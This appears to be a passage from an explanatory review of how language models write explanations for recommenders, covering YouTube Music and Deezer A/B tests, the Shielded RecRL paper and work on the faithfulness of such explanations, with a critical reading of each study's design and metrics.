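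During development, a second Gemini model scored how well the suggested artists fitted each group of music. The share of groups that passed rose from 64.8% to 74.4% after the engineers improved their instructions. This check did not assess how the app's ranking model worked.

The existing shelf already gave reasons, using templates such as "For Fans of" followed by an artist's name. The two-week A/B test compared this version with one that added suggestions and written reasons from Gemini. Engagement with the shelf rose by 22.43% (95% confidence interval 16.93% to 27.93%), and a measure of discovery rose by 8.07% (0.90% to 15.24%). Songs from the new source accounted for only a 4.1% increase in views.

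To separate the effects of the written reasons and the new source of suggestions, Liu and colleagues switched off each one for some users. Removing the reasons lowered engagement almost as much as removing the whole system, while removing the new source of suggestions left engagement about the same. The reasons therefore seem to explain most of the engagement gain. Removing either part lowered the discovery measure somewhat. The paper gives no figures for these comparisons, so each part's share can't be calculated.

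The comparison may also not fully separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the songs. The shelf shows only songs with a reason attached, and a song gets a template reason only if it is similar enough to something the person already plays. Other songs can appear with reasons written by Gemini. Switching those reasons off could therefore remove some songs as well as some text, even though Liu and colleagues kept the pool of candidates the same. The shelf also appeared in the top three positions on the home page more often after the launch, which could itself have raised engagement.

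The control group saw short template reasons, so the test measures the benefit of replacing those with more personal ones, not the benefit of showing reasons at all. It also doesn't compare a deep ranker with a transparent one, because both versions used a deep model to rank the songs.

### Captions on an unchanged recommender

A test at the music service Deezer separated the effect of text from that of recommendations more cleanly. Deezer gives each user five personal playlists a day, which used to have generic titles beside album covers and a few artists' names. In *Music Playlist Captioning at Scale with Large Language Models*, Delcluze, Briand and colleagues (2026) replaced the titles with short captions such as "Indie Folk". A language model wrote captions for about 5,000 groups of similar artists instead of for each user's playlists. This took under 15 minutes and cost about a dollar.

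In September and October 2025, the captions were tested on millions of users, with no change to the recommendation algorithm. The share of users who played a recommended playlist rose by 24.9%, and the share who streamed in at least three weeks rose by 16.9%. The share who showed signs of satisfaction, such as saving tracks or listening for a long time with few skips, rose by 11.5%.

If all three shares are of the same group of users, satisfaction rose less than use did, and the satisfied share of those who played a playlist fell by about 11% (1.115/1.249 ≈ 0.89). This could be because the captions attracted people who were less interested to begin with. More people were satisfied overall, though, so the captions did more than attract users who ended up disappointed.

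The captions worked without explaining the recommendations. A caption like "Indie Folk" describes what is in a playlist, which helps someone decide whether to play it, but not why the algorithm matched it to them. A company could add such captions to EASE or to a deep recommender, so the gain isn't a reason to prefer either.

### Training an explainer without changing the ranking

Tiwari and Chauhan (2026), in *Shielded RecRL*, looked for a way to add written reasons to a recommender without changing its ranking. They trained a matrix factorization on Amazon purchases of fantasy and romance books, then froze it. A small language model received the user's reading history and the recommended book's description, and learned to write a reason. Its training maximised this reward:

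reward = 0.5 × min(words/40, 1) + 0.3 × share of relevant keywords used + 0.2 × grammar score

The reward does not depend on how the recommender chose the book. A well-punctuated text of 40 words with no relevant keywords would score 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7, higher than the trained model's average of 0.62. In a manual check, 8% of the explanations contained made-up details about books, and 12% were too generic.

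Tiwari and Chauhan report a 22.5% higher click-through rate with explanations than without, but they simulated the clicks using a formula that assumes more appealing explanations get more clicks. The formula adds 0.3 times the explanation's estimated appeal to the recommender's score and converts the total to a probability. If the recommender's score is 0, an explanation with an appeal of 1 raises the probability of a click from 50% to 57%.

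The recommender's NDCG@10 was 0.230 before training and 0.231 after. A frozen recommender should score exactly the same on the same test, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The result isn't evidence that a transparent model could match a deep one, because the same recommender ranked the books both times, and printing any text under them would have left the NDCG unchanged. Tiwari and Chauhan nevertheless write that their results challenge the assumption that explanation systems must trade interpretability against accuracy.

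### Good reasons that aren't the real ones

*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, separates explanations meant for users from efforts to make the model itself easier to analyse. An explanation can help a user without helping an engineer find a fault. Suppose YouTube Music's older retrieval model finds a song because people with similar histories played it, and a deep ranker puts it first. If Gemini has separately suggested the same artist, the app attaches Gemini's reason to the song, perhaps that the artist has warm vocals. That reason may be accurate and suit the listener, but neither the retrieval model nor the ranker used it.

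Some systems write explanations before determining who will see them. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes one that generates several explanations for each item. A language model checks each draft and returns failed ones for revision up to three times, and a personalization model then chooses the best fit for each user. This approach keeps costs to a few thousand dollars a week. However, the text can't explain why the recommender chose the item for a particular person, because the system wrote it for the item and a broad group of users.

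User ratings don't reliably expose false explanations. Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, found in an online experiment with 759 people that film recommendations with contextualized reasons met people's needs better than those with generic ones. But a reason can seem relevant without being true. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* had language models rate explanations on six qualities, including satisfaction and persuasiveness, and a false explanation could score well on both. A company that chooses explanations by user ratings or clicks may therefore choose less faithful ones.

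Deletion tests can reveal more, but neither the YouTube Music paper nor *Shielded RecRL* reports one.

A language model can misstate a counterfactual explanation when putting it into words. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) had three language models turn counterfactuals into ordinary prose. For two ways of generating the counterfactuals, the models averaged 0.72 to 0.91 for linguistic quality but only 0.34 to 0.39 for correctness. Further training raised correctness to between 0.40 and 0.51. The counterfactuals were hard to summarise, with an average size of about 16.

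A written explanation of a recommendation is easier to check when the recommender is a linear model such as EASE, because a simple program can compare the explanation with each past purchase's exact contribution to the recommendation. A language model could still improve the wording, as long as the shop rejects any explanation that names the wrong purchase.
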